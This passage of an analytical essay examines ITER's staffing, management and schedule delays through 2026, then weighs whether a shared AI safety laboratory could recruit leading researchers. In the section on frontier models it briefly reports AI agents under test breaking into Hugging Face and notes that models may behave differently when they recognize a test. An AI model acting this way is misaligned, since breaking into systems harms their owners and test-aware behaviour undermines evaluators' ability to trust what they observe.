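Some of the faults that the reviewers found in ITER's management were the council's. According to Fusion for Energy, every schedule the council approved was determined by a political wish to finish by a certain date rather than by a realistic assessment of what the ITER Organization and the agencies could deliver. Even a better manager would have struggled to meet such a schedule, and might have lost the job for saying it was unrealistic.

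ITER also had serious technical problems. The central magnet needs superconducting cable that can survive 60,000 pulses of current, but samples that two Japanese companies supplied in 2010 deteriorated after about 6,000. The American engineers who had to build the magnet found a New Jersey supplier whose material performed well in tests in 2012, and they urged Japan to buy it. Japan refused because it had campaigned to make the cable itself. More than two years after the first samples failed, engineers got good results by twisting the Japanese cable more tightly.

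No manager could have avoided the original failure, because the material is brittle and nobody had used it in quite this way. But a laboratory that bought its own cable could have shortened the delay by ordering from New Jersey as soon as the tests succeeded. Japan was right that its firms could solve the problem, but it could not be sure of that when it refused.

### Whether staffing was a cause or a symptom

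Low morale was mostly a result of how the project was organized. Khatchadourian found that key technical staff had left and that others had taken leave for stress. Many of those who remained blamed the delays more on the way the organization worked than on the physics or engineering. One physicist told him that people were anxious that the project would collapse. Motojima attributed the low morale to incessant work and to the fact that most staff could see neither the construction site nor the components that factories were making abroad. Neither explanation suggests that ITER's engineers were weak. Even the council member who complained to Khatchadourian of rotten leadership insisted that the project was "executable".

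The appointment of senior managers is a more likely cause. National allocation of posts can lower quality by excluding better candidates, but there is little evidence of that at ITER beyond Motojima's own complaint. There is much stronger evidence that it created unnecessary posts and divided loyalties, since Bigot, Iotti and the Madia team all described one or the other. Even with the best candidate in every deputy's post, ITER would still have had too many deputies, each representing a government.

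Choosing the director-general from one country was riskier, because that appointment affected everyone else's work. Japan had a strong fusion programme and several people who could have led a research institute, but few people anywhere had also managed a multinational construction project of this size.

Accounts of Motojima's leadership are mostly hostile and often anonymous. People who had worked closely with ITER officials told Science that he insisted on consensus and met every day with a small group of Japanese staff outside the normal management structure. He declined to comment. The council also worked by consensus, so it is hard to tell how much of this was his preference and how much the organization required of him. Dismissing the head of magnets was his own decision, though, and ITER lost 26 years of experience as a result.

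The distribution of staff was another cause. The organization was top-heavy and had too few people doing work on which the success of the assembly depended. Chiocchio had 28 people, out of around 500 employees, to resolve conflicts among about ten million parts. At a meeting that Khatchadourian attended, a member of the team warned that only more people could prevent a further delay.

ITER's own explanation of its delays left people out almost entirely. In his June 2014 foreword to the ITER Organization's annual report, Motojima named unresolved problems where components meet, late designs and design reviews, and lengthy procedures for approving contracts and documents. The list is accurate but covers only the immediate causes of missed dates. Motojima was also unlikely to include leadership, since the council had decided to replace him.

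Outsiders also gave more weight to organization than to individual ability. A 2015 talk to the American Physical Society, *ITER--Is it a model For International Scientific Cooperation?*, listed what such a project needs: a complete design, strong systems engineering, an experienced organization, a cost estimate backed by industry, and someone in charge. It found many of these missing at ITER. Only the experienced organization depends mainly on recruitment, and a new body could hardly have had one. Steve Cowley, then head of the British fusion laboratory at Culham, similarly told *Science* that ITER had had to create a project, a design, a laboratory and a culture all at once.

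The European agency also had trouble making decisions, although its staff did not have to reflect seven members' contributions. Ernst & Young consultants found its procedures "cumbersome" and said it had not been ready to operate when it became independent in 2007, according to Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013). National allocation of posts at ITER cannot explain the agency's problems. A new organization that must spend public money under the supervision of many governments is likely to be slow whoever works there.

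Progress in 2015 suggests that poor staff were not the main cause. The design of the buildings moved forward within months of Bigot's decision to stop changes, although he had inherited nearly the same staff, agreement and division of work from Motojima. This is only a rough test, because Fusion for Energy also changed its director in March 2015 and the design was closer to completion by then. The improvement may owe as much to those factors as to anything Bigot did.

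## ITER since 2015: reform, staff complaints and delays

The council sent Bigot's new schedule to an independent panel chaired by Albrecht Wagner, a former director of the German accelerator laboratory DESY. In April 2016 the panel found that the project had performed much better over the past year and that its staff were highly motivated. It accepted 2025 as the earliest possible date for the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, but warned that the schedule had no slack. A month later the US Department of Energy advised Congress to stay in the project until at least 2018. In November 2016 the council adopted December 2025 as the official date for first plasma, with experiments using deuterium and tritium to follow in 2035.

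ITER met every milestone the council had set for 2016 and 2017, whereas in the year to August 2013 it had met only about half of its planned milestones. The comparison overstates the improvement under Bigot, because the council was now counting only major steps.

### A larger and older staff

The ITER Organization had 515 staff in 2013, according to Nuclear Engineering International, and more than twice as many ten years later. The table draws on the ITER Organization's *Social Reports* for 2016, 2017 and 2018, its *Report on Human Resources 2019* and later reports in the series. A dash means there seems to be no public figure.

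| End of year | Staff | Turnover during the year | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 642 | – | 43.2 |
| 2016 | 740 | 4.6% | 43.4 |
| 2017 | – | 5.6% | 43.6 |
| 2018 | 858 | – | – |
| 2019 | 929 | 5.3% | 44.0 |
| 2020 | 989 | 3.8% | 44.7 |
| 2021 | 1,035 | 6.3% | 45.1 |
| 2022 | 1,069 | 7.0% | 45.3 |
| 2023 | 1,102 | 4.7% | 45.6 |
| 2024 | 1,092 | 5.0% | 46.3 |
| 2025 | 1,092 | 5.5% | 47.7 |

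Turnover never rose above 7 per cent, even in the project's worst years. Because of the pandemic, it was low in 2020, when few people changed jobs, and higher in 2021, when the ITER Organization reported that a significant number resigned to go home after long absences. Departures peaked in 2022, when Bigot died in office and the French nuclear regulator stopped part of the assembly.

The staff aged because ITER hired many people in their thirties during its expansion and then hired fewer. People under 40 were 41 per cent of the staff in 2016, 33 per cent in 2020 and 16 per cent in 2025. All 217 people who were in their late thirties in 2020 have since turned 40 or left. The number of newcomers fell from 111 in 2022 to 45 in 2024 as staff numbers approached the council's limit. In 1987, an outside panel warned CERN about the same pattern.

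Bigot reorganized the staff again in January 2020, as the main work moved from design to assembly. The ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2020* calls the new structure "construction-focused". His joint project teams had already brought agency and central engineers together, but evidently not closely enough, since his successor still listed closer integration with the agencies as a priority, according to the *Report on Human Resources 2022*.

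### What former ITER staff alleged

The harshest public account of Bigot's management came from Michel Claessens, ITER's head of communications from 2011 until March 2015, when Bigot, 23 days into his term as director-general, ended his contract. In *ITER*, a report addressed to the European Commission, the European Parliament and the ITER council among others, Claessens (2021) accused the organization of silencing or dismissing employees who spoke honestly about its problems.

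He said that colleagues had told him of dozens of potentially unlawful dismissals, illegally altered contracts and waves of resignations. They also described an unofficial team that reported directly to Bigot, bypassed the normal managers and created a climate of fear. In one case, he said, a senior nuclear expert learned from the monthly list of departures that she had lost her job, a few days after a French news story in which she had spoken frankly about safety.

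Most of these claims rest on anonymous conversations, and Claessens had a personal grievance. A few can be compared with other evidence:

- **Dismissals:** Claessens cites a June 2018 judgment of the International Labour Organization's tribunal in favour of a former head of personnel. She had lost her job in a single day. The judgment supports his account of that case, but not his estimate of dozens.
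- **Resignations:** ITER's figures do not show waves of resignations before 2021. They do show a rise from 37 departures in 2020 to 73 in 2022, which the end of the pandemic could also explain.
- **Schedule:** He predicted in 2021 that the first experiments would probably begin in 2031, when the official date was still 2025. The council has since moved them to 2034.

Claessens also reported that an ITER employee had attempted suicide in October 2021 and attributed the attempt to stress at work. No public finding confirms the cause.

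Two specialists in beryllium, a toxic metal that ITER planned to use to line the vessel, complained under their own names. Physics Today's *Further delays at ITER are certain, but their duration isn't clear* (2022) reported that Robert Winkel resigned in March 2022, saying that supervisors had ignored his recommendations and failed to consult him. His wife, Kathryn Creek, had left two years earlier, blaming pressure to weaken her advice. Alain Bécoulet, ITER's head of engineering, replied that the machine would give the same protection against beryllium as against radiation. But he called the original choice of beryllium "nonsense", partly because of its toxicity, and wanted to eliminate the metal.

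ITER later replaced beryllium with tungsten in its plans, which supports the two experts' concern about the material but does not settle whether managers had mistreated them. Losing both of a laboratory's specialists in a hazard is a staffing problem that a turnover rate of 7 per cent does not reveal.

In 2023 ITER introduced a whistleblowing policy to encourage a "speak-up culture" and revised its rules on conflicts of interest, according to the ITER Organization's *Report on Human Resources 2023*. The report does not present either step as a response to Claessens.

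### Fusion for Energy

In May 2021 an engineer at Fusion for Energy, the European domestic agency in Barcelona, died by suicide, and in a note he blamed his situation at work. In its letter *Request to open an independent investigation into the suicide of a colleague* (2021), the EU staff union Renouveau & Démocratie asked the agency's director, Johannes Schwemmer, to have outsiders investigate.

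The agency's governing board appointed a panel of three, which in November found no direct link between work pressure and the death. Staff rejected that assessment in a resolution published by U4U, another union, because they thought it ignored their steadily worsening working conditions. Three unions then called a half-day strike for the morning of 24 November, according to U4U's *Notice of Industrial Action* (2021), and most of the agency's 440 or so staff took part.

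A panel can reasonably doubt that work caused a particular suicide, since the causes are usually complex, without settling the complaint that the workplace was unhealthy. Management and the unions both asked the European Anti-Fraud Office to investigate further, but by May 2022 it had not agreed to do so.

In February 2022 the European Parliament's committee on budgetary control held a hearing on ITER. Schwemmer told the members that a survey of mental health risks had identified excessive workload as one of them. The agency later said that the survey was not specifically about the death. The value of the work the agency managed had risen from €500 million a year in 2016 to €1 billion. Schwemmer promised more medical and psychological support and regular meetings with the unions, and asked for 34 more staff.

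He also defended his record, pointing out that fewer than 3 per cent of staff left each year and that their jobs were secure. Cristiano Sebastiani, a union representative, replied that people stayed because they were devoted to building the reactor. Both could be right, since staff who care about a unique machine may put up with conditions that would make them leave an ordinary employer.

Fusion for Energy's *F4E Long Term HR Plan* counted 733 people working on its tasks in 2019, a total that must have included many who were not staff, and projected that the agency would need a fifth fewer by 2027. The plan assumed that ITER would produce its first plasma in 2025. When the work took longer, the agency had to manage it with a workforce that it had expected to shrink.

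Fusion for Energy's *2021 Highlights* (2022) acknowledged the death and called 2021 a very difficult year. The unions were not satisfied. In *Urgent need of Commission's increased support to Fusion for Energy (F4E)* (2024), the union Renouveau & Démocratie again linked the death to working conditions and asked European commissioners to support the agency's reorganization. By then Schwemmer had left. The unions' account is one-sided because they represent the staff who were complaining, but the agency's own survey supports them on workload.

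### Barabaschi's changes

Pietro Barabaschi, an Italian engineer, became ITER's director-general in October 2022. He had led the European side of JT-60SA, a tokamak in Japan. He had also been acting director of Fusion for Energy in 2015, so he knew the project from the agencies' side.

His largest change was a matrix organization, which took full effect in January 2025. Each staff member belongs to a specialist unit, such as mechanical structures or electrical engineering, and can be assigned to a project that needs those skills. A welding engineer might work on vacuum vessel repairs for a year, then move to another project without changing units. This makes it easier to move people to the most urgent work, but each engineer now has two managers, whose priorities may conflict.

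Managers also became a slightly smaller share of ITER's staff, going from 122 of 1,069 in 2022 to 115 of 1,092 in 2025. At the end of 2024 Barabaschi had two deputies, whereas the founders had given each member a deputy post.

In 2023 he simplified the requirements and began advertising posts across a wider range of grades, which lets a younger engineer start at a lower grade instead of having to meet the requirements for a senior one. The jump in applications in 2025 was largely a recovery, because ITER had received about 3,500 in both 2020 and 2021. The share of staff under 40 has fallen, so the change has not yet made the staff younger.

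In 2024 ITER began a two-year plan to prevent psychosocial risks, which are risks to health from the way work is organized, such as excessive workloads or conflicts with managers. It also adopted a set of values (collaboration, accountability, respect and excellence). Adherence to its values was already part of the annual appraisal. In 2025 it improved benefits for expatriates and parents.

There seems to be no published staff survey that would show whether the plan is working. The closest measure is sick leave, which averaged 4.3 days per person in 2019, fell below three during the pandemic and reached 5.0 in 2024 and 4.9 in 2025. The rise does not suggest improvement, but it is only weak evidence of stress, because an older staff would take more sick leave anyway.

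### Who joined and who left

The ITER Organization reports that the share of newcomers from outside Europe rose from 42 per cent in 2022 to 69 per cent in 2025. The share rose because the number of European newcomers fell from 64 to 18. The number of non-European newcomers also fell, from 47 to 40, so the higher share does not mean that ITER recruited more people from under-represented members. Most of the rise in the share came in Barabaschi's first full year, when it reached 61 per cent.

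The mix of nationalities did change between 2022 and 2025, as the number of non-European staff rose by about 66, to 395. Russia, which was already closer to balance than Japan or the United States, gained about 26 posts, Japan about 20 and the United States about six.

India lost about seven posts, although it was the least represented member. ITER's 2025 chart puts turnover among Indian staff at 31.6 per cent, up from 22.2 per cent in 2024 and 8.3 per cent in 2023. The 2025 figure is consistent with six departures divided by the 19 Indians who remained at the end of the year. Divided by the average number during the year, the rate would be a little over a quarter. With so few people, a single departure changes the rate by about five percentage points.

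Still, Indians made up a tenth of all departures in 2025 but less than 2 per cent of the staff. Whatever their reasons for leaving, giving priority to under-represented nationalities in hiring does little to raise their numbers if employees from those countries leave faster than ITER replaces them.

### The schedule of 2024 and the causes of delay

In the summer of 2024 ITER gave up its 2025 start date, which few people had believed in for some time. Barabaschi's new schedule, Baseline 2024, has research starting in 2034, the magnets reaching full power in 2036, and deuterium-tritium experiments beginning in 2039. He estimated the extra cost at about €5 billion.

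The nine-year gap between 2025 and 2034 exaggerates the delay. Under the old plan, ITER would have produced its first plasma in a brief test of an incomplete machine, then stopped to finish building it. The new plan installs more equipment before the start. The best comparison is the date for operating with deuterium and tritium, which is now four years later.

The total cost is harder to state because the members value their components differently. In 2017 the EU estimated its 45.6 per cent share at €18.1 billion for the years to 2035, which implies about €40 billion for all the members. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated that the total would be $65 billion if all the work were done in the United States.

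Officials have offered several explanations for the delay, and their estimates overlap. In 2022 Bécoulet attributed about 20 months to the pandemic, which closed factories and made ships scarce. That February, Massimo Garribba of the European Commission told the European Parliament that construction would finish at least 17 months late, and blamed late contributions from several members and the difficulty of making unique components. The two figures can't be added together, because a factory that had trouble welding a component in 2020 was also short of workers and materials.

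Faulty components probably account for the largest part of the delay. The first sectors of the vacuum vessel arrived from South Korea with edges that did not match closely enough to weld. Later, ITER found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields, the panels that protect the very cold magnets from heat. It had already lowered one sector, with its shield and magnets, into the assembly pit in May 2022, and had to lift the whole module out in 2023 for repair. Barabaschi said early that year that the repairs would take months or even years. ITER installed the second repaired module in June 2025.

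In January 2022 the French nuclear regulator ordered ITER to stop assembling the vessel. It was concerned about the misaligned sectors, the thickness of the concrete radiation shielding and the total weight on the foundations. Bécoulet expected the order to delay work by only a couple of months. Since ITER could not have welded the damaged sectors properly anyway, the order added little to the delay caused by the defects and may have prevented a worse one.

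Management made the delay longer in at least three ways. The 2016 schedule had no slack, so every defect and late delivery threatened the final date. Bécoulet acknowledged that ITER had given the regulator a very detailed model of the building when the regulator had asked only for safe limits, and that ITER was then "trapped" by details that were still changing. Claessens warned in 2021 that ITER planned to put damaged sectors in the pit to avoid missing a milestone, although repairs there would be very difficult. The later removal of the module gives his warning some support, but ITER also had to deal with the cracked pipes.

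Quality control is harder to judge. Claessens cites the regulator's July 2021 finding that some welders' qualification certificates were false. More or better inspectors might have caught this and the manufacturing defects sooner. But the parts passed through suppliers, a domestic agency and the ITER Organization before they reached the pit, and no public investigation has shown whose staff should have noticed.

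There is little evidence that a shortage of good staff directly caused the delays. ITER filled its posts and kept most of its people throughout these years, and no official estimate attributes any of the delay to vacancies. Overwork at Fusion for Energy may have slowed its decisions, though nobody seems to have measured the effect. On this evidence, defective components and the pandemic would have delayed even a well-run ITER by years. Poor decisions added to the delay and helped keep an unrealistic target date in place until 2024.

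### The job cuts of 2026

In November 2025, council members noted that work was ahead of Barabaschi's new schedule and under budget. Seven months later, the council ordered him to cut staff.

The main public account of the cuts is U4U's *What are the consequences of staff cuts decided by the ITER Organisation* (2026), a letter of 12 August to Barabaschi and a senior Commission official. The union represents staff of the Commission and Fusion for Energy, not of ITER, and it opposes the cuts, but its letter quotes messages from Barabaschi and gives dates. According to the letter, he told staff on 1 July that the council expected a shortfall of about €170 million a year, or a fifth of ITER's income. He expected to cut 6 to 8 per cent of staff posts, or 66 to 87 people.

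The staff cuts would save between €9 million and €12 million a year, or about 6 or 7 per cent of the shortfall, based on the 2025 average of about €142,000 per person, excluding internal tax. ITER also plans to postpone work on about twenty systems, which would reduce other spending by about €200 million by the end of 2028. It chose mainly work that does not determine when research can start, and hopes to catch up when funding recovers. It therefore still plans to start research in 2034, but has less room for new problems.

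The union mainly objects to how ITER treated the people concerned. The council changed the staff regulations in June, just before the cuts. The new rules reduced the notice period for abolished posts from six months to four and the maximum compensation from twelve months' pay to eight. (Elsewhere in the letter, the union says notice fell from nine months to three, which does not match its own table.) Someone with 12 years of service would receive 12 months of notice and compensation combined, instead of 18.

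ITER invited volunteers first and closed that offer on 10 July. On 22 July, during the summer holidays, it wrote to staff whose posts it intended to abolish and gave them five working days to respond. U4U says the letters did not identify the posts, and that earlier in July managers had confirmed some of these people's objectives for the rest of the year. ITER made its final decisions on 31 July, and the contracts end on 30 November 2026.

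Barabaschi told staff that the process would comply fully with the regulations. According to the union, his message of 31 July explained the reasons for the cuts and the help available, but also referred repeatedly to possible disciplinary proceedings against people who disclosed the circumstances of the dismissals. If the union's account is accurate, those references were at odds with the speak-up culture that ITER had promised three years earlier.

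ITER's low turnover until 2025 suggested that renewable contracts gave engineers enough security. The cuts weaken that conclusion, because ITER signed or renewed several contracts in late 2025 that ran to 2030 and then changed the conditions for ending them. An engineer considering a move to Provence with a family now has a reason to ask for more money or stay at home.

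## Would a shared AI safety laboratory attract leading researchers?

Fusion engineers who dislike ITER's terms have few other large tokamaks to work on, but AI safety researchers can choose among several rich companies. Campaigners have nevertheless proposed CERN as a model for AI research since about 2018, though they disagree about whom such a laboratory should employ.

### What the proposals say about staff

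The Confederation of Laboratories for AI Research in Europe (CLAIRE), a network of researchers, proposed the plan closest to CERN's practice. The plan was for a central hub for up to 800 researchers, with support staff and computing facilities but no permanent academics, according to Times Higher Education's *Scientists split as Europe paves way for ‘Cern of AI’* (2020). Leading scholars would receive large research grants and spend part of their time at the hub without moving there. CLAIRE hoped that temporary placements would reassure governments that feared for their own AI programmes. If each scholar spent a quarter of the year there, the hub would need 3,200 of them to fill 800 places.

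Another group, the European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems, preferred a network of centres and compared it to EMBL's several sites. The European Commission's scientific advisers similarly proposed a distributed institute in 2024 to help academics use AI in research. Science Business reported that their chair, Nicole Grobert, thought a single building was outdated now that many people work from home. Kimmo Koski, who runs Finland's national computing centre, added that most CERN scientists are based elsewhere. Holger Hoos, a founder of CLAIRE, answered that any such project needs "a visible focal point". Most of CERN's users are indeed based elsewhere, but they all depend on one set of machines near Geneva.

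*CERN for AI*, a 2024 report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, put more weight on hiring. It proposed a laboratory with 3,000 staff that would build its own advanced models and study how to make them trustworthy, at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. It recommended appointing a respected chief scientist and programme directors first, because well-known people attract others, and gathering the researchers in one city. The report also said that CERN employs some 70 per cent of the world's leading particle physicists, which confuses its employees with its users. Hiring 3,000 employees is much harder than attracting 12,000 users.

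*Building CERN for AI*, a follow-up from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, added a second way to take part. Programme directors would fund teams at universities and companies, while in-house teams would do the sensitive work. The laboratory could set its own salaries and would have no nationality rules.

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, proposed that a growing coalition of companies and countries merge their work on the most advanced AI into one civilian project. He argued that the best security engineer and the best safety researcher currently help only one company each, and perhaps not the one with the most powerful models. His project would therefore draw mostly on people the companies already employ.

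Chatham House, a London policy institute, examined the version closest to a shared AI safety laboratory, a narrower body that would do safety research without necessarily building its own models. Supporters expect it to attract people who want to work for the public good and to give students an alternative to a career in a large technology company.

The European Commission has so far chosen something looser than a shared laboratory. In October 2026 it invited companies and foundations to pledge models, computing time, data and training for scientists (The Brussels Times, *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research*). The scheme, RAISE, runs three online platforms. Earlier that year, Hoos and Irgens complained in *The European Commission is playing with words* that the Commission's initiatives fell far short of a real CERN for AI.

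The companies have started to give outsiders more access. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within a company and have about the same access as its employees. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. A month later six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had Anthropic computers and office space, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organizations, one of which, Apollo Research, is sending six people for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but thought the terms fell short of Altman's pledge.

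### The argument from precedent

CERN and EMBL have drawn strong scientists for decades without offering company shares or, in most cases, permanent posts. A shared AI safety laboratory could expect to do the same if five conditions that helped them also held for it:

- It has an instrument that researchers cannot use elsewhere.
- Employers gain by lending it their people.
- Its pay has to compete mainly with that of universities and public institutes.
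- Its researchers can publish their results.
- Its work can wait while governments negotiate.

### An instrument that nobody else has

Physicists went to CERN because the LHC was there. In AI safety, the nearest equivalent is a frontier model, one of the most capable systems of its time, and the computing power to train and run it. Companies own nearly all such models and computing power. Juijn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the EU's eight public supercomputers held about 32,000 AI chips, while Microsoft was aiming for 1.8 million by the end of that year.

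They proposed to buy 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips, which they thought would put the laboratory level with the leading companies by 2026. But according to the Centre for Future Generations, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure in 2025 alone, more than twice the laboratory's proposed three-year budget.

AI hardware also ages much faster than an accelerator. The LHC began operating in 2008 and still has no rival, while the think tank estimates that an AI chip lasts four years on average. Replacing the €24.5 billion of equipment in its plan every four years would cost about €6 billion a year, nearly five times what all of CERN's members contribute. Some of that money pays for buildings that last longer, but governments would still have to renew their commitment far more often than CERN's members do.

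A safety laboratory could try to borrow the companies' models instead of building its own. Chatham House warned that the laboratory's researchers might then be "behind the curve", which would make the jobs less attractive. They would also work further from where the risks arise.

Sending finished models to a shared site would solve only part of the problem. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that no test of a final version could have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models, and a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo wants to sell or supply embedded evaluation, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the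 incident supports it. Much of what safety researchers need to study is a company's training process, which cannot be moved to a shared site.

A shared laboratory could still offer researchers the chance to compare several companies' systems, which no single company can. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI cannot normally examine how the other company trains its models. METR now has agreements with both, so its staff may see things that better-paid researchers at either company cannot.

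Unique data can also attract researchers. In October 2026 the French AI company Mistral agreed to work with CERN, which holds about a million terabytes of data from the LHC, to build a model of particle collisions, according to Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare*. Juijn and colleagues proposed a unit that would collect reports of dangerous AI behaviour from companies and stay independent of regulators, so that companies would be less afraid to report. An archive of these reports could draw researchers even if the laboratory owned no frontier model, but companies would have to hand over embarrassing records.

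### What an employer gains by lending

An AI company that lends a good safety researcher to a shared laboratory loses that person's work in a race with its rivals and may teach them something, whereas a university that sends a physicist to CERN shares in the discovery and gives nothing valuable to a competitor.

The lending model from the section on ITER's associates needs only one more term to show this. A lender's gain from lending a person whose work is worth *a* becomes

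G(a) = (rk + c − 1 − ℓ)a + p

The new term, *ℓ*, is what the company loses when its knowledge reaches competitors. As before, *r* is the chance of return, *k* is knowledge, *c* is credit and *p* is payment.

Suppose the person returns four times in five and the credit is worth 0.3. A leading company has little to learn, so let *k* be 0.5, and much that could leak, so let *ℓ* be 0.4. If the person's work is worth 100, the company loses 70 by lending them. A company that is further behind, with *k* at 1.5 and *ℓ* at 0.1, gains 40 from the same loan. The laboratory would therefore get the best people from the companies that know least about frontier models.

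Even without leaks, companies would probably lend too few people. Suppose a project costs one company 100 in lost work and saves each of five companies 30. The five would save 150 in total, but no company would spend 100 alone to save 30. Chatham House argues more generally that profit-driven firms may undersupply shared goods such as tests of a model's reliability. Requiring all five to contribute would help, provided the laboratory could turn down weak candidates.

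In 1987, 14 rival American chip makers and the US government founded Sematech, a research consortium in Texas that relied heavily on staff lent by the companies. Its first head was Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, and it lasted for decades. But the members were reluctant to share their most valuable manufacturing knowledge, and the consortium soon turned from joint work on production to improving the firms that supplied them all with equipment. The companies lent people mainly for work that did not threaten their lead.

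AI companies have so far cooperated while keeping their staff in-house. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's released models and published the results. The Commission likewise invites mostly models, computing capacity, software and data as contributions under RAISE. Universities fit the CERN precedent much better than companies do, since they would gain computing power and share the credit for any papers.

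### Pay

AI safety researchers can compare a public laboratory's offer with a company's, whereas CERN's physicists compare its offer with a university's. In 2025 and early 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, advertised research posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year. Over the same period Anthropic advertised safety research posts in San Francisco at roughly $300,000 to $500,000 or more, before any shares. Press reports put OpenAI's average stock award in 2025 at about $1.5 million per employee. OpenAI's Sam Altman said that year that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, a claim that Meta played down.

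The largest offers went to a small number of people who build models, so a typical safety researcher would give up less. But even ordinary advertised salaries differ by a factor of two or three, whereas the gap between CERN and Swiss industry was 9 per cent in 2021.

The same salary would be worth more at a treaty laboratory than at a national institute, because the laboratory's staff would not pay national income tax. A British salary of £145,000 leaves about £89,000 after tax and national insurance. A tax-free salary of £145,000 would be worth as much as a taxed British salary of about £250,000, or around $330,000. That is close to the lower end of Anthropic's range, though it would not come with shares.

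A laboratory that also buys frontier computing power could offer researchers high pay without greatly increasing its budget. Juijn and colleagues assumed an average of €500,000 a year for each member of staff, about three and a half times ITER's labour cost per head. Staff would account for €4.5 billion of the €31.5 billion total, so doubling the allowance for pay would raise the budget by 14 per cent.

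If the United States joined, the Noblemaire principle would oblige governments to accept Californian salaries for AI researchers, which would be politically difficult because their own ministers and professors earn far less. CERN's council has declined to close a much smaller pay gap. The laboratory could pay researchers more than other staff in the same grade, but that could lead to lawsuits like those at JET.

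### Publication and secrecy

Like CERN's physicists, safety researchers can publish a good deal, including general methods and studies of models that anyone can download. Chatham House suggests that research into the inner workings of models may not need the latest systems.

Work on frontier models is harder to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some information could help malicious users and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Under Anthropic's arrangement with METR, METR can publish without approval, but Anthropic can remove narrowly defined material. METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. Evaluators with the lowest level of access need Anthropic's approval to publish. Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

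These limits affect recruitment differently for each group. Company researchers are used to keeping secrets, but a postdoctoral researcher needs papers to get the next job, and a university gets no credit for work that nobody may read. Staff who owe confidentiality to a former or lending employer could discuss less, and the risk to them can be serious. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees, two of whom blamed their contacts with evaluators, while the company cited mishandled information.

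Juijn and colleagues would divide the laboratory into an open tier and a secure one. The secure tier would strictly limit access to models, run a programme to detect insiders who leak, and occasionally test employees' integrity. Brundage suggests going further by dividing technical secrets among different groups, so that one leaker could not reveal everything. He concedes that this would cause cultural problems and might be impractical.

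Security checks could also restrict hiring by nationality, even if the formal hiring rules do not. By the best-known estimate, about half of the world's top AI researchers earned their first degree in China, and many of them now work in the United States. A secure tier that in practice rejected Chinese nationals would lose a much larger share of good candidates than CERN loses through its membership rules.

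### Waiting for a treaty

Konrad Seifert recounts that a French official read out a proposal for a shared European laboratory at a conference in Lausanne in December 1949. The treaty that created CERN took effect almost five years later, in September 1954. Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. A safety laboratory that took as long as CERN to set up would open to study systems its founders had not foreseen when they set its terms.

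Eleven countries had set up a provisional CERN by early 1952, and its groups were designing accelerators before the last governments ratified the founding convention. A provisional AI safety laboratory could also hire before its treaty was ratified, but its first recruits would have to leave secure jobs for a body that might never get a permanent budget.

The Centre for Future Generations proposes setting up the laboratory as an EU joint undertaking rather than by treaty. This is the legal form of EuroHPC, the partnership that runs Europe's supercomputers. EuroHPC was operating ten months after the Commission proposed it, but it hired slowly. It had only 36 staff by the end of 2023, which it attributed to its small administration and a shortage of specialists.

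Companies and evaluators reach agreements even faster. METR had people inside Anthropic about five weeks after the September pledge, and OpenAI signed with its four partners about nine weeks after it. But a company can end such an agreement more easily than a state can leave a treaty. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own reviewers, as Reuters notes. Slow negotiation would matter less for basic AI research than for tests of a particular model, which can lose most of their value when its successor appears.

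### Why some leading researchers might still come

Some scientists accept lower pay for work they value. In a 2004 study, the economist Scott Stern compared the job offers that individual biologists had received from several employers and found that firms that let their scientists take part in open science paid about a quarter less. If AI researchers value freedom and public benefit to a similar degree, a laboratory could offer somewhat less than a company. A discount of a quarter is far too small to cover a pay gap of two or three times, but researchers who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe may care far more about their work than the average biologist does.

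Public AI safety institutes have already hired well-known researchers. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at Google DeepMind, joined the British institute, and Paul Christiano, who had led work on controlling AI systems at OpenAI, joined the American one. By 2025 the British institute had more than a hundred technical staff. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, see hiring like this as the way for a public project to avoid losing the competition for talent.

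Juijn and colleagues call such appointments "instrumental" in attracting others. That is plausible, but they give no figures for applicants or refused offers. Their third example, Yoshua Bengio, became scientific director of a British government research programme while keeping his post in Montreal, so his case fits the user pattern better than staff hiring.

The Centre for Future Generations reports that the EU's AI Office, also a public body, struggled to attract technical talent and renowned leaders, including a lead scientific adviser, while the British institute avoided bureaucratic obstacles. This comparison suggests that salary rules and the speed of hiring matter more than whether an employer is public. However, Britain also had the advantage that Google DeepMind and many of its former employees were already in London.

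Researchers who move for the mission also want to know that it will last. In June 2025 the US government renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". A council of many states could not change a laboratory's purpose as easily, so a treaty organization has an advantage in recruiting people who rank the mission above pay.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies backed an international effort to pace the development of AI. They are promising recruits, but supporting a statement is much easier than leaving a job, and some may prefer to press for caution from inside their companies. If one in twenty of them moved, the laboratory would gain about 55 people. That would give a small safety laboratory a strong start, but it would be less than 2% of the staff of an organization of 3,000.

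Low pay could also select the wrong people. Company salaries rise steeply with ability, while a public scale usually has a ceiling, so the best candidates would give up the most by joining. A laboratory that relied on commitment alone would get some exceptional people who care little about money and others who had no better offer, and its selection boards would have to tell them apart.

### A laboratory on the CERN pattern

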